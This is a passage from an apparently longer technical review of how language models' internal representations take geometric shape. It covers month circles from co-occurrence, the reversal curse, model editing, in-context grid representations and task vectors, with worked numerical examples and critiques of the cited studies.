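The next step is to factorise the table by finding one vector w_i per word such that w_i·w_j is close to M_ij. The standard method uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of the table is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate for every word. Word vectors have far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has words, so the last step keeps only the leading components, those with the largest eigenvalues. Earlier work showed that training word2vec amounts to nearly the same calculation.

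Here is the calculation for the four seasons, with invented scores:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Resulting vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | (0.89, 0, 0.45) |
| Summer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | (0, 0.89, 0.45) |
| Autumn | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | (−0.89, 0, 0.45) |
| Winter | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | (0, −0.89, 0.45) |

The list (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.6, because the spring row gives 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and the summer row gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, and (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0.8. The first two lists are the leading components, and together they place the seasons on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only scores for pairs.

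### Why the months form a circle

The scores in the example depend only on the interval between two seasons. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry, and in English Wikipedia they found that it holds well for the twelve months. Write C(s) for the score of two months that are s months apart. Multiplying the table by a wave with k cycles per year gives, for month i,

Σ_s C(s) cos(2πk(i + s)/12) = λ_k cos(2πki/12), where λ_k = Σ_s C(s) cos(2πks/12)

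The sine terms cancel because C(s) = C(−s), so every such wave is an eigenvector, whatever the scores are. If the scores fall smoothly as the interval grows, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, apart from a constant component that shifts all months equally. The cosine and sine of this slowest wave are the two coordinates of a circle. The next pair, with two cycles per year, has smaller eigenvalues and bends the circle into a saddle.

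Historical years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. The curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, because Wikipedia contains so much text about them. Low-frequency waves dominate, so a linear probe can estimate the year from a few leading components.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with hidden states in Gemma 2 2B. The shapes matched well. For the word vectors, the theory also predicted the relative sizes of the components, though not their absolute scale. "May" sat off the circle because the word is also a verb, but in Gemma this distortion faded when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

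The table does not fix the geometry completely. Word2vec gives each word one vector as a centre word and another as a neighbour, and the data constrain only the dot products between the two kinds. A matched change of coordinates preserves those products, as it does for hidden states and unembedding vectors, but can stretch the circle into an ellipse. Any such change keeps the months in the same order around the loop. Karkada and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming a particular starting point for training.

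### A circle without the months' own statistics

To test whether the circle comes from sentences that mention two months, such as "from March to April", the researchers set every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, the value for chance. They describe this as removing all such sentences, although they left the table's other entries unchanged. Word vectors with 1,000 numbers each still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original month–month entries.

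Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A table of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but a table with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words was not. Recovery also depends on compression. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the altered table, including its zeros. With 1,000 dimensions, they mainly capture patterns that many words share, and changing 144 entries hardly affects those patterns.

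The result shows that a shape can reflect the statistics of the whole vocabulary, not just of the words on it. But the researchers altered a table rather than retraining a language model. For Gemma, the evidence that co-occurrence causes the circle is that the shapes match.

### Frequent facts and rare ones

The data also affect whether a model represents a relation between two things linearly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen factual relations in OLMo, whose training text is public, and in GPT-J. For each relation they approximated the model's computation from subject to answer with a single linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer and o is the last hidden state before the answer. They used the map to edit hidden states, for example to make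 the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar, and measured how linear the relation is by the share of edits that worked.

The share of edits that worked correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer occurred together in the training text, more strongly than with the frequency of either one alone. Over 90% of edits worked once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. These thresholds applied early in training as well as late. Among five highlighted relations, the one between a country and its largest city was the most linear, while those between companies and their chief executives and between stars and their constellations were the least.

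Given five examples, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although only 44% of the edits worked and a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. Linearity is therefore a better sign of how often a fact appeared in training than of whether the model can answer correctly. Merullo and colleagues also estimated how often answers appeared in GPT-J's training text, using how well the linear maps worked and the model's answer probabilities. Of these estimates, 65% were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when they used answer probabilities alone.

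All of this evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the frequencies and retrained the models. Frequent relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways. For instance, a country changes its capital far less often than a company replaces its chief executive.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a more exact law for small linear networks. Their inputs vary in shape and colour, and α is the cosine between the circle-to-square direction among red items and the same direction among blue items. For the inputs and the targets separately, ν measures how strong the interaction between shape and colour is relative to shape itself. After training,

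α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the directions become parallel. With ν_in = 0.25 and ν_out = 0.04, α is 0.82. A probe that learned shapes from red items makes fewer mistakes on blue ones when α is higher. If the blue squares and circles lie four standard deviations apart, its error on them is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. In ReLU networks, the inputs matter more and the targets less. The data cause the geometry and the geometry determines how well the probe transfers, but only for two concepts in an idealised network.

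### Two ways to store a fact

Many facts are arbitrary pairs that no pattern in the rest of the text implies. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways of storing them. In associative memory, each entity u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), nearly perpendicular to all the others, and a matrix W works as a lookup table:

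score of v given u = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all stored pairs

In geometric memory, the vectors themselves hold the facts, and the score in the simplest case is Φ(u)·Φ(v).

Suppose the training data include the facts that A is next to B, B is next to C, and C is next to D. A geometric memory could place the four at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees on a unit circle.

| Pair | Stated in the data? | Lookup score | Geometric score |
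| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 0.87 |
| A and C | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and D | No | 0 | 0 |

The geometric scores put C closer to A than D is, although no example pairs A with C or D. The lookup table gives both pairs the same score. With geometric memory, however, A scores highest with itself, so the model needs another mechanism to avoid answering "A".

### Finding paths that training never showed

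To find out which kind of memory transformers use, Noroozizadeh and colleagues adapted a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed in 2024 to make language models fail. The task uses path-star graphs, in which many separate arms branch off from a root. One graph had 10,000 arms of five nodes each, or 50,000 nodes besides the root. Each node was an arbitrary token.

The researchers trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on two kinds of examples. In edge examples, the input was a node and the target was a neighbour. These examples covered every edge in both directions. In path examples, the input was the node at the tip of an arm and the target was the whole path from the root to that tip. Only 75% of the arms had path examples. The remaining arms appeared in training only as single edges, and the researchers tested whether the models could write out their paths.

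The difficult step is the first one out of the root, where the model must choose among 10,000 arms. After that, each node has only one neighbour further out. In the strictest version, the models trained on this choice alone, so later nodes on the path could not help. Accuracy on unseen arms reached up to 100%, and on the harder graphs it was still far above the 1 in 10,000 expected from guessing. Mamba, a network without attention, also succeeded. But when the graph was in the prompt instead of the weights, transformers stayed at chance even with 20 arms or fewer.

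A model that stores the graph as a lookup table should fail at this task. Starting from the tip, it would have to look up the previous node, then the one before it, and so on back to the root, with feedback only on the final answer. One wrong step makes that answer as wrong as if every step were wrong, so gradient descent gets no signal of partial progress. The search should therefore grow exponentially with the length of the arm. Unseen arms share only the root with the training arms, so the model cannot piece together stretches it has memorised. Models with frozen embeddings, which cannot store the graph geometrically in those embeddings, failed at the task.

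With geometric memory, the task takes a single step. In the trained models, the embedding of an arm's tip was closer in direction to the embedding of that arm's first node than to those of other arms' first nodes. The model can therefore choose the root's neighbour whose embedding is closest to the tip's. The path examples teach it this rule, and the edge examples position the nodes of the unseen arms in the space.

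### Why the result is a puzzle

This arrangement can arise without path examples. The same pattern of cosines appeared in a model trained on edges alone, and such a model reached high accuracy on unseen arms after brief further training on the first step.

The model seems to have enough room for a lookup table. According to earlier theoretical results, a layer using vectors of 384 numbers can store roughly 384², or about 147,000, associations, while the graph with 50,000 nodes has 100,000 edges if each direction counts separately. Small models with frozen embeddings also memorised all the edges of small graphs. Geometry appeared even without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), so neither is necessary for it.

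A lookup table is not hard to learn either. In wide networks on a tiny graph, gradient descent found one in two steps, whereas the geometry took about 100. Geometric storage also saves little space. In a graph with about as many edges as nodes, listing the edges takes roughly as much space as giving each node a position, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues put the difference at a factor of two at most. They leave open whether training has a subtler bias, such as one toward solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

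The source of the information about distances is clearer. Let the table A have a 1 for each pair of neighbouring nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Its power Aˡ counts the walks of l steps between each pair of nodes. Aˡ has the same eigenvectors as A, but each eigenvalue is raised to the power l, so eigenvalues of 2 and 1 become 32 and 1 after five steps. The leading components of A therefore describe which nodes are connected over many steps. The month circle also came from leading components, but there the vectors had too few dimensions to keep the rest. In the researchers' two-layer networks, the vectors had more dimensions than the graph had nodes, and training still kept mostly the leading components.

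Transformers showed a less tidy version of this geometry, perhaps because they mix it with a lookup table. When the embedding and unembedding tables were separate, neighbouring nodes sometimes ended up far apart and nodes two steps apart ended up close together, so a plot of cosines may not show the distances the model has stored. The graphs were artificial and the models modest in size. Results have been mixed on two-step questions in ordinary language, such as what the calling code of someone's birthplace is.

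### The reversal curse

On the large graphs, the models needed every edge in both directions. Without the reverse edges, they showed the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" often cannot say who directed "A Journey Through Time". Swapping the terms in a statement does not always give a valid test, because "every poodle is a dog" does not imply that every dog is a poodle. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse through inverse relations, such as "directed" and "was directed by".

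The usual explanation of the reversal curse is that a model that predicts text from left to right learns to produce B from A but not A from B. *DiffER* (2026) describes the result as a one-way memory, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse. Such a memory is a lookup table, whereas in the simplest geometric memory Φ(u)·Φ(v) equals Φ(v)·Φ(u), so the curse could not arise. The need for reverse edges suggests that real transformers fall short of this ideal. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) traces the curse in a one-layer transformer to the solutions that gradient descent favours, and proves that a simple change to the training data can help.

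Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, argue that the reversal curse depends on how a model represents relations. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained 27 transformers on sentences about them. For half the families, the training data left out who was whose father or mother, though these facts could be inferred from the other relations. Every model memorised the training facts, but all those trained with weight decay below 1 failed on the missing ones. With more weight decay, some models got nearly all the missing facts right and others still failed.

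The researchers compared a successful and an unsuccessful model by fitting a matrix M_r for each relation r, so that sᵀM_r o is near 1 if o is the r of s and near 0 otherwise. Here s and o are the hidden states of the two names. This form has a useful property:

sᵀ M_husband o = oᵀ M_husbandᵀ s

If a matrix maps a wife to her husband, its transpose maps a husband to his wife. In the middle layers of the successful model, the matrices identified over 95% of relations, and their transposes and products worked for inverse and combined relations. In the unsuccessful model, the matrices did little better than the one-third expected by chance. This is a good account of why one model generalises, but Kim and colleagues did not alter this matrix structure to see whether the model's answers changed.

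A model can also escape the reversal curse without a shared representation of the two directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary training with methods that hide some words and train the model to restore them. On invented celebrities, ordinary training left reversal accuracy near zero, while hiding words raised it to 86.4% in BERT and 45.0% in Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

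Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal vectors just before the answer to a question and to its reverse. The two vectors were about as far apart as those for different facts. A probe given the difference between two such vectors could not reliably tell a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. They conclude that the models had probably stored the two directions as separate entries.

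The two studies may not conflict. The probe tested for a constant step from a fact to its reverse, but Kim and colleagues found no constant step for most relations even in their successful model, so the probe could have missed a structure like theirs. The reversal curse may also be partly a failure of retrieval. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that models that cannot produce the reversed answer can sometimes pick it from a list.

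### Invented associations and damaging edits

A geometric memory that lets a model infer unstated relations can also lead it to infer false ones. In the four-node example, A and C have a score of 0.5, so a model asked for A's neighbour may give C some probability. Noroozizadeh and colleagues name this as a likely drawback of geometric memory and cite earlier work on it, but they did not measure it.

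Changing a stored fact carries a similar risk. Suppose someone edits the four-node memory so that A is also next to D. Training could do this by moving D from 90 to −30 degrees, which raises the score of A and D to 0.87. But the score of C and D then falls from 0.87 to 0, so the model loses the fact that C is next to D. In a lookup table, adding the new pair would leave the old one unchanged. Kento Nishi and colleagues studied such damage in 2025 in transformers trained on artificial graphs. They found that edits can break up the learned arrangement, which they called representation shattering, and that greater disruption was associated with worse reasoning.

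Kim and colleagues found that structure can also protect unrelated facts when a model is edited. They fine-tuned one layer at a time to replace the husband in 50 facts per model. Nearly all the edits succeeded, both in models with the structure and in models without it. Where the matrices M_r worked well, the model also updated the implied facts, such as the new husband's wife and the children's father, and kept unrelated facts more intact. Models without the structure almost never updated the implied facts. Across models, the accuracy of the matrices explained 94% of the variation in how far edits spread. Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the structure was clearest.

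The two studies used different editing methods and different data, which may be why structure was fragile in one and helpful in the other. It is unknown whether large pre-trained models contain such matrices. Kim and colleagues think a single structure is unlikely to cover all the knowledge in such a model, so an edit that spreads correctly in one area might do damage in another.

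## Geometry that forms while the model reads a prompt

The facts stored in a model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but a prompt can give familiar words new positions in the model's representation space as the model reads. Researchers test this with structures they invent, so the model cannot have learned them from its training text. The question is whether the new positions help the model answer.

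### A grid that the prompt never mentions

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited. The model had to continue the walk, so any neighbour of the last word was a correct answer.

They averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages with PCA. As the prompt grew longer, the averages at layer 26 formed the grid. In a second experiment, they assigned the words to positions on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were close together at layer 6, presumably because of their ordinary meanings, and far apart at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a blog post by jackransome, replicated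 the basic finding.

To measure the fit without a plot, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of neighbouring words i and j

A low energy means that neighbours on the grid have similar hidden states. The energy is also zero if all words share one vector, so it is informative only while the words' vectors stay distinct. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's probability for valid next words began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

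The prompt changes the geometry less if the words already have an order. When the ring consisted of the seven weekdays in a shuffled order, the first two PCA directions still showed the calendar circle, and the shuffled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, the model continued the shuffled walk well with enough context.

### Copying as a rival explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) points out that a model can solve this task by copying. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so this prediction is always a valid step. Disabling these heads made the model substantially worse at the task.

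Copying could also produce the geometry as a by-product. To find out what followed "apple", the circuit needs each position to hold some information about the word before it. Take four words A, B, C and D on a ring, with perpendicular vectors a, b, c and d of length one, and let attention add half of the previous word's vector to each hidden state. A follows B half the time and D the other half, so the averages for A and B are

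a + ¼(b + d) and b + ¼(a + c)

The distance between neighbours A and B falls from 1.41 to 1.12, while A and C stay 1.41 apart. A PCA plot then shows the four words as a ring in the right order, although no part of this toy model uses the ring.

Park and colleagues had considered copying as an explanation and rejected it, because a model that could copy after seeing each word once or twice would have improved faster at first than Llama did. But real copying may need more repetitions. The researchers also found that changing hidden states along the main PCA directions affected accuracy. This result fits both explanations, because in the toy model the same directions encode the identities of the words, which copying also requires.

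### Maps that the model cannot consult later

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use the grid later in the same prompt. It used three sizes of Gemma 3 as well as OLMo 2 13B, with grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. In one version, the model continued a walk that was already the start of its own reply. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word after a few formatting tokens. The models reliably gave a valid word in the first version but struggled in the second, although their hidden states matched the grid or line about equally well in both.

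Copying would explain this gap, because the rule "predict what followed A" applies only while A is the last token, and the formatting tokens come after A.

Lepori and colleagues then added a second task. After the walk, the model saw up to ten examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two steps below it on the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of a walk, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' hidden states also reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. They call such representations inert, meaning that a researcher can read them but the model does not use them.

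Four commercial reasoning models from 2025 (two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5) did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. Much stronger models released since then may do better.

### Stating the order outright

A prompt can also simply state a new order. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the calendar had changed and listed the only valid order of the days. They asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" and took the hidden state at the last token before the answer, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. They then calculated the rank correlation between the distances among the seven average states and the number of steps between the days. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was 0.87 for the stated order and −0.03 for the calendar.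 When the prompt instead described the days as parents and children in a family tree, their states sorted by level in the tree.

This result need not conflict with the weekday result of Park and colleagues, because the two come from different positions in the prompt. Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the day words. David and Fomin also found the calendar order at the day word, and found the new order only towards the end of the question.

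To test whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin replaced the hidden state of the day in the question with that of another day. When they did this at suitable layers, the model always answered with the day that followed the substituted one in the prompt's order. Random vectors of the same length produced that answer only 14% of the time, which is the chance rate. The experiment shows that the model reads the identity of the day from that state, but not that it uses the ring, because a model that reads "Tuesday" instead of "Monday" can look up Tuesday's successor in the prompt's list. David and Fomin acknowledge that they have not identified which direction carries the effect.

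The models' errors also suggest that they look up answers rather than rotate points on a ring, since rotation could move four steps as easily as one. The two largest models answered one-step questions almost perfectly, but they answered only 57% and 44% of all questions with one to six steps correctly. When they worked through the steps in writing, they got 99% to 100% right. Smaller models were worse at adopting the new order, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept using the calendar order.

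Context also shifts different words in different ways. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into sentences about, for example, feelings or categories. In 23 models, the strongest direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in how the words moved. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and this pattern was similar enough across models that one model's shifts helped to predict another's. A probe fitted in one context can therefore fail in another, as happens when directions for truth shift during a conversation.

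### Two measures of an abstract code

A feature's direction helps a model generalise only if later layers can read it the same way under new conditions. Neuroscientists call such a code abstract and measure abstraction in two ways. Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a probe trained under some conditions and tested under others. The parallelism score is the average cosine between the shifts in representation that a change in the feature causes under different conditions, so it is 1 if all the shifts point in the same direction.

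Take a game with two possible rules, in which the model sees the made-up word "baf" or "teq". Here are two ways to place the four combinations in a space with three axes:

| | Parallelogram | Code that does not transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "baf", rule 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| "teq", rule 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| "baf", rule 2 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| "teq", rule 2 | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
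| Parallelism score for the rule | 1 | 0 |
| Probe trained and tested on both words | 100% | 100% |
| Probe trained on "baf", tested on "teq" (CCGP) | 100% | 50% |

A probe trained on both words can separate the rules in either arrangement by adding the second and third coordinates. A probe trained only on "baf" learns to use the second coordinate, which also works for "teq" in the parallelogram. In the other arrangement, the rule moves "teq" along the third axis, so the probe always outputs "rule 1" for that word.

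CCGP can fall while the parallelism score stays the same. If both "teq" points in the parallelogram move up by 3 along the second axis, the steps stay parallel, but the "baf" probe now classifies both points as "rule 2" and CCGP falls to 50%. Adding 1.5 times the first coordinate to the second has this effect, so an invertible change of coordinates can change CCGP. The rotations and uniform rescaling that RMSNorm permits change neither measure.

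### Words whose answers reverse

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, June 2026) applied both measures to a game played by people and language models. On each trial the player sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" or "dru", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answer for every word reverses without warning. A session has up to 320 trials.

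A player who learns each word separately must relearn four answers after every switch. A player who has understood that all the answers reverse together can get the other three words right after one surprise. Zeng and Wang call this inference, and they tested it on the first trial with a different word after the surprise.

They recorded sessions from 58 people and kept the 41 who got at least 80% of all trials right. They also analysed 328 sessions from 11 open Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models read the game's history as lines of text and chose whichever of "left" and "right" had the higher logit. After each choice, the text showed the correct answer, even if the model had chosen the other one.

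Zeng and Wang first excluded sessions in which the player had not learned the answers by the end of each block. They then labelled a session as showing inference if accuracy on the test trials was significantly above 50%. With 12 switches, for example, a player had to get at least ten right. In the sessions that showed inference, people answered over 90% of the test trials correctly and models about 80%. But only 16.2% of the open models' sessions showed inference, a much lower share than among people. Larger models showed inference more often.

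They then measured how the models represented the rule, using hidden states just before the word appeared and just after it. They combined the middle layers and used only trials that the model got right:

| Measure of the rule's representation | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCGP, before the word | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Parallelism score, before the word | 0.60 | 0.70 |
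| Ordinary probe accuracy, after the word | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| CCGP, after the word | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Parallelism score, after the word | 0.47 | 0.55 |

After the word, the differences were largest in the last third of the layers. In both groups, a probe could almost perfectly identify which word the models had seen, so inference was associated specifically with a more abstract representation of the rule.

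### Sorting the sessions by success

Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions by the models' answers, not by their hidden states, so the comparison is not circular. But each group combines sessions from different models, and large models both showed inference more often and had hidden states from which the rule was easier to decode. Suppose a small model shows inference in 1 of 30 sessions and always has a CCGP of 0.5, while a large one shows it in 20 of 30 and always has 0.8. The average CCGP is then 0.79 for sessions with inference and 0.58 for the rest, even though neither model's CCGP changes with inference. Zeng and Wang's significance test does not remove this effect, because it shuffled the labels across all sessions. Comparing sessions within each model would remove it.

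The hidden states also come mostly from trials well after a switch, whereas inference concerns the moment just after one. Even in sessions without inference, a probe for the rule transferred with an accuracy of 0.88 before the word appeared. The models in those sessions usually represented the rule in a transferable form, so they probably failed to update it quickly or to apply it to the next word.

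In the sessions with inference, Zeng and Wang compared correct trials with errors and found that the representation of the rule was less abstract on errors, particularly in its parallelism. This comparison controls for much of the difference between models. However, errors cluster on the first trial after a switch, before the text reveals the new rule. Even a model with a perfectly orderly representation would still represent the old rule on that trial, and the probe's output would be scored as wrong.

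People were excluded if their accuracy was below 80%, while models faced a looser filter and only had to learn the answers before each switch. This difference probably exaggerates the gap between people and models in how often they showed inference.

### Training the geometry directly

Changing the geometry is a stronger test than sorting. Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the open models with a loss that penalised only steps that were not parallel and did not depend on the models' answers. In the example above, the loss for the rule would be one minus the cosine between the step for "baf" and the step for "teq", which is 0 for the parallelogram and 1 for the other arrangement. The loss included similar terms for the response and the size of the reward.

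This training raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the test trials from 0.45 to 0.63. Applying the loss only to the last third of the layers improved accuracy by 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the middle third and a statistically insignificant 0.05 for the first third. Ordinary fine-tuning on the text of other games raised the share of sessions with inference further, to 76.1%, and made the code for the rule more parallel, though its loss had no geometric term.

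To compute the loss, however, the researchers had to label each trial with the true rule, the correct response and the reward. The model can learn from these labels to track the rule more accurately, whether or not parallel steps are useful in themselves. Training with the same labels to make the rule readable, without requiring parallel steps, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the parallel steps, but the study compared the trained models only with untrained ones and with models trained at other depths. Its results show that training hidden states without a language-modelling loss can improve inference, but not that the parallelogram causes the improvement.

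### Task vectors for familiar and new tasks

The reversal game has only two rules, but a prompt can set many tasks through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small". Earlier research found that hidden states in the middle layers then contain a task vector, a component that represents the task and steers the answer. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studied how training produces such vectors, using small transformers trained on artificial sequences.

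In one experiment each sequence consisted of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model had to work out which. Say that dice A, B and C show a six with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that each is equally likely at the start. After two sixes, the probabilities of the dice are about 66%, 24% and 11%. In the trained transformers, the hidden state was approximately an overall average, plus a vector for the last roll, plus a mixture of task vectors θ:

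β_A θ_A + β_B θ_B + β_C θ_C

The weights β closely followed the probabilities of the dice. Changing the weights moved the model's predictions towards those for the new mixture, so the model uses the weights. This is similar to the triangle of belief states in the work on artificial machines, with the dice in place of the machine's states.

For a die that was not in training, mixing known dice generally gives wrong predictions, and the model does better by counting the rolls in the prompt. Yan and colleagues gave three common tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among a varying number of rare tasks. Models mixed the tasks they knew when there were few rare tasks, and switched to using the statistics of the prompt when there were many. The switch depended on the amount of data per rare task, and disappeared when that amount was held constant.

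The geometry differed too. Three task vectors, measured from their average, lie in a plane, but a six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary freely, so no point in the plane can represent every new die. Yan and colleagues prove that accurate predictions on sufficiently varied new tasks push the hidden states out of the space of the task vectors. In their experiments, the states for new tasks became nearly perpendicular to it. They then removed either the space of the task vectors or a small perpendicular space that they had found by optimisation, and measured how much of the benefit of reading the context the model lost:

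| Training sequences | Task-vector space removed: familiar tasks | Task-vector space removed: new tasks | Perpendicular space removed: familiar tasks | Perpendicular space removed: new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Symbols that depend on the previous symbol | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Values above 100% mean the model did worse than it would have without context. Removing random perpendicular directions gave values of only 2% to 3% on new tasks. This is strong causal evidence that these small models handle familiar and new tasks in different parts of the space.

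Evidence from large pre-trained models is weaker. In 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues compared familiar tasks, such as giving antonyms or French translations, with versions that altered the input or answer in an unnatural way. As examples accumulated, hidden states for familiar tasks generally moved towards the right task vector, while those for altered tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. Gemma 3 4B was an exception. Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. The researchers also did not intervene to test whether these models use the two spaces.

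Yan and colleagues leave open how the perpendicular space produces correct answers for new tasks, and why it is perpendicular when their theorem requires only some distance. They also do not know which kinds of natural text fit their account, which assumes that the task and the last few tokens are enough to determine what comes next. When they trained a transformer on balanced brackets scattered among random symbols, its hidden states never settled on a task vector, because the next bracket depends on all the earlier ones.

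### Straighter paths through the space

The hidden states at successive positions trace a path through the space. If the path were straight with equal steps, a model could predict the next state by repeating the last step. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, examined whether such paths become straighter as a model learns from its prompt. With x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for the hidden states at one layer, the steps and the angle between them are

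vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, cₖ = the angle between vₖ and vₖ₊₁

A path through the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) turns by an angle of 0 degrees, and a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees. Straightening is the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later layer. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the points does not change it.

In Gemma 2 27B, the path of representations for ordinary prose became straighter up to the middle layers, but straightened much less when the tokens were shuffled. For random walks on a six-by-six grid of words, increasing the prompt length from 64 to 1,024 tokens gave straighter paths and better predictions. The correlation between straightening and the logits of valid neighbours was 0.99, but this figure comes from averages at five prompt lengths, and anything else that grows steadily with prompt length would also correlate with those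 logits.

Another grid had four words at each point, and the walk showed one of them at random. Hosseini and colleagues left some word pairs from neighbouring points out of the prompt. The model still favoured these pairs over invalid ones, and its paths straightened, which copying exact word pairs cannot explain. However, the four words at each point shared a category, such as animals or food, so the model could have learned from the prompt that food words often follow animal words, without representing the grid.

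Few-shot tasks gave a different result. In prompts such as "Q: Latvia A: Riga", the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter with more examples. The path through the question became less straight after the first example, and the path through the answer did not change significantly, even though the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly. An answer of one or two tokens leaves little path to measure, but in riddles the path through the answer was clearly less straight after eight examples than after none.

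Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different strategies for continuous text and for question-and-answer tasks. Straightness therefore increases with the predictability of a continuing sequence, but it is not a general sign that a model has learned a task from its prompt. They did not test whether bending or straightening the paths changed the predictions, so even in prose and grid walks, the straighter paths could be a result of good prediction rather than its cause.

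## Dimension, rank and separability as predictors of performance

Straightness describes how a model handles one prompt. Other measures summarise a whole model's geometry in a single number, such as how many dimensions its hidden states effectively use. If such a number, measured on familiar data, could predict how well a model performs on unfamiliar data, geometry would pass the third of the four tests, which requires predicting new cases. This sometimes works for image classifiers, but the evidence for language models is much weaker, and researchers disagree even about whether a high number is a good sign.

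### Four measures

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the set. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, since one angle specifies any point on it. Its linear dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it, is 2. The curve of character counts in Haiku has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of about 6.

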